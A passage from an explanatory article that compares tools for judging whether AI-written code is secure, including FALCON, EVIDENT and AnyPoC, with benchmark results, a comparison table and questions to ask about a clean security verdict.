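One of the rules covers missing authorization. The script marks a protected record with a unique string, and the rule reports a flaw if the program returns that string to someone who should not have access. This rule could expose the missing check in the employee function if the task description states who may see which files.

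If FALCON finds no counterexample after running at least one valid attack, it returns "secure", which Le and colleagues define to mean only that no accepted attack exposed a violation within the budget. If no valid attack ran, it returns "no-evidence", a category BlueCodeAgent lacks.

FALCON drops this distinction when it supplies rewards for training. Code with a "no-evidence" verdict earns the full security reward, because Le and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing correct code. The model that reads the records must also choose between "secure" and "insecure", even when the evidence is weak.

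Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other sources of feedback. GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to the 119 tasks in CWEval and revised them over five rounds, using one kind of feedback at a time. Hidden tests then measured the share of programs that both worked and were secure. The table shows the change in that share from the first round to the last, in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Programs it rated secure | Programs that worked and were secure in hidden tests |
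|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that reads the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The model that read the code gave more and more clean verdicts, but the hidden tests found no improvement. Lunghi and colleagues saw a similar gap when they used conventional analyzers to guide the writing of code for RiskyPy. The share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the study's separate judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

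FALCON does better partly because its judge has an easier question to answer. Le and colleagues ran CWEval's tests, whose results are known, and had FALCON classify the records. It missed 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the violations, depending on the model, and flagged 2.7 percent of the harmless runs. Models that read the source code missed 27 to 30 percent of the insecure cases and flagged 37 to 51 percent of the secure ones. But FALCON was given an attack that worked, so its low miss rate doesn't show how it would do on flaws for which it would have found no attack.

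Gains were smaller on whole projects. On SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in existing Python projects, FALCON raised the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard by three to five percentage points for each of four models, to only 17 to 25 percent.

FALCON's rewards also worked better in training than those from REAL, the analyzer-based scheme. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with FALCON produced working, secure code on 68.7 percent of new tasks, compared with 57.1 percent for REAL. Combining the two rewards raised the figure to 70.9 percent.

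A stricter rule is to drop any report that nobody can demonstrate. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to write a test showing each reported bug, then has a separate agent rerun the test and check the result. The system discards the report if it can't produce a valid test.

AnyPoC was tested on 96 true and 96 false reports about large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. With Claude Opus 4.5, it rejected 82 of the false reports but also 28 of the true ones. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it rejected 92 false and 33 true reports. Half of the false reports came from a pool that AnyPoC had already rejected, so its results on the false reports are probably too favorable.

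Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a report can be true even if no valid test exists for it. Their rule suits people who want to find some real bugs among many unreliable reports. In their own search, three researchers reduced about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs. The rule is a poor basis for a clean verdict, because it would discard about three in ten true reports.

### The rules side by side

The results below come from different code and measure different things. Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they use the same warnings and evidence.

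| System | Who decides | What closes a warning or clears the code | False alarms left standing | Real flaws missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 | A conventional analyzer | The harness passes three checks and the analyzer rules out the error | 58 of 160 | 0 of 40 | About $0.50 and 10 minutes per warning |
| The same evidence, with GPT-5.5 deciding | A language model | The model considers the error impossible | 62 of 160 | 4 of 40 | Not reported |
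| SecCodeBench-V2 | Expert-written tests, or a panel of models for a few cases | The code passes every attack test, or most judges call it safe | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| FALCON | Fixed rules, then a model for unclear cases | At least one valid attack ran and none exposed a violation | 2.7% of harmless runs | 0.2–0.9% of violations that an attack had triggered; others not counted | With GPT-5.2, judging costs about 7% as much as having the model read the code; attacks are extra |
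| AnyPoC with Claude / Codex | An agent that reruns the test | No valid test demonstrates the bug | 14 / 4 of 96 | 28 / 33 of 96 | $5.02 / $2.61 per report |

### What to ask about a clean verdict

Someone who receives a clean verdict should ask whether any tests ran, since BlueCodeAgent can return one without running any. They should also ask whether the tests reached the code under review. Le and colleagues discarded about one in eleven of FALCON's attack scripts after running them, because the record did not link the result to that code.

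If tests did run, it matters how many there were and which weaknesses they looked for. FALCON flagged 24 of 119 programs when GPT-5.4 wrote one attack per program. It flagged 48 when GPT-5.4 wrote 10 to 20, and the number flagged had not leveled off.

Having the wrong idea of a flaw makes it harder to find. When Le and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to between two and five attacks, it exposed violations in 32 programs without a hint, 31 when they named the correct weakness, and 20 when they named a wrong one. BlueCodeAgent bases its tests on the warning from its first reading, so a reader needs to see that warning to know what the tests checked for.

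Readers should also ask whether the judge withdrew a warning, and why. EVIDENT keeps the harness, the result of each check and Eva's findings, so another person can inspect them and repeat the analysis. A model's written explanation cannot be rerun. If the judge withdrew the warning because of a note that some protection exists, someone should have checked the note against the code, as Liu and Gao did in a separate model call.

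Even a valid reason for closing a warning may apply to only one build of the program. EVIDENT analyzes the code under the kernel's build settings. In one case, the reported operation could never run because a setting was disabled, so closing the warning was correct for that build but might be wrong for another.

Finally, the reader should ask for the judge's measured miss rate, along with how many real flaws the test contained and where they came from. AnyPoC rejected 19 to 25 percent of the true reports written by a language model but 40 to 44 percent of those filed by people, so a miss rate measured on one kind of report would have been a poor estimate for the other.
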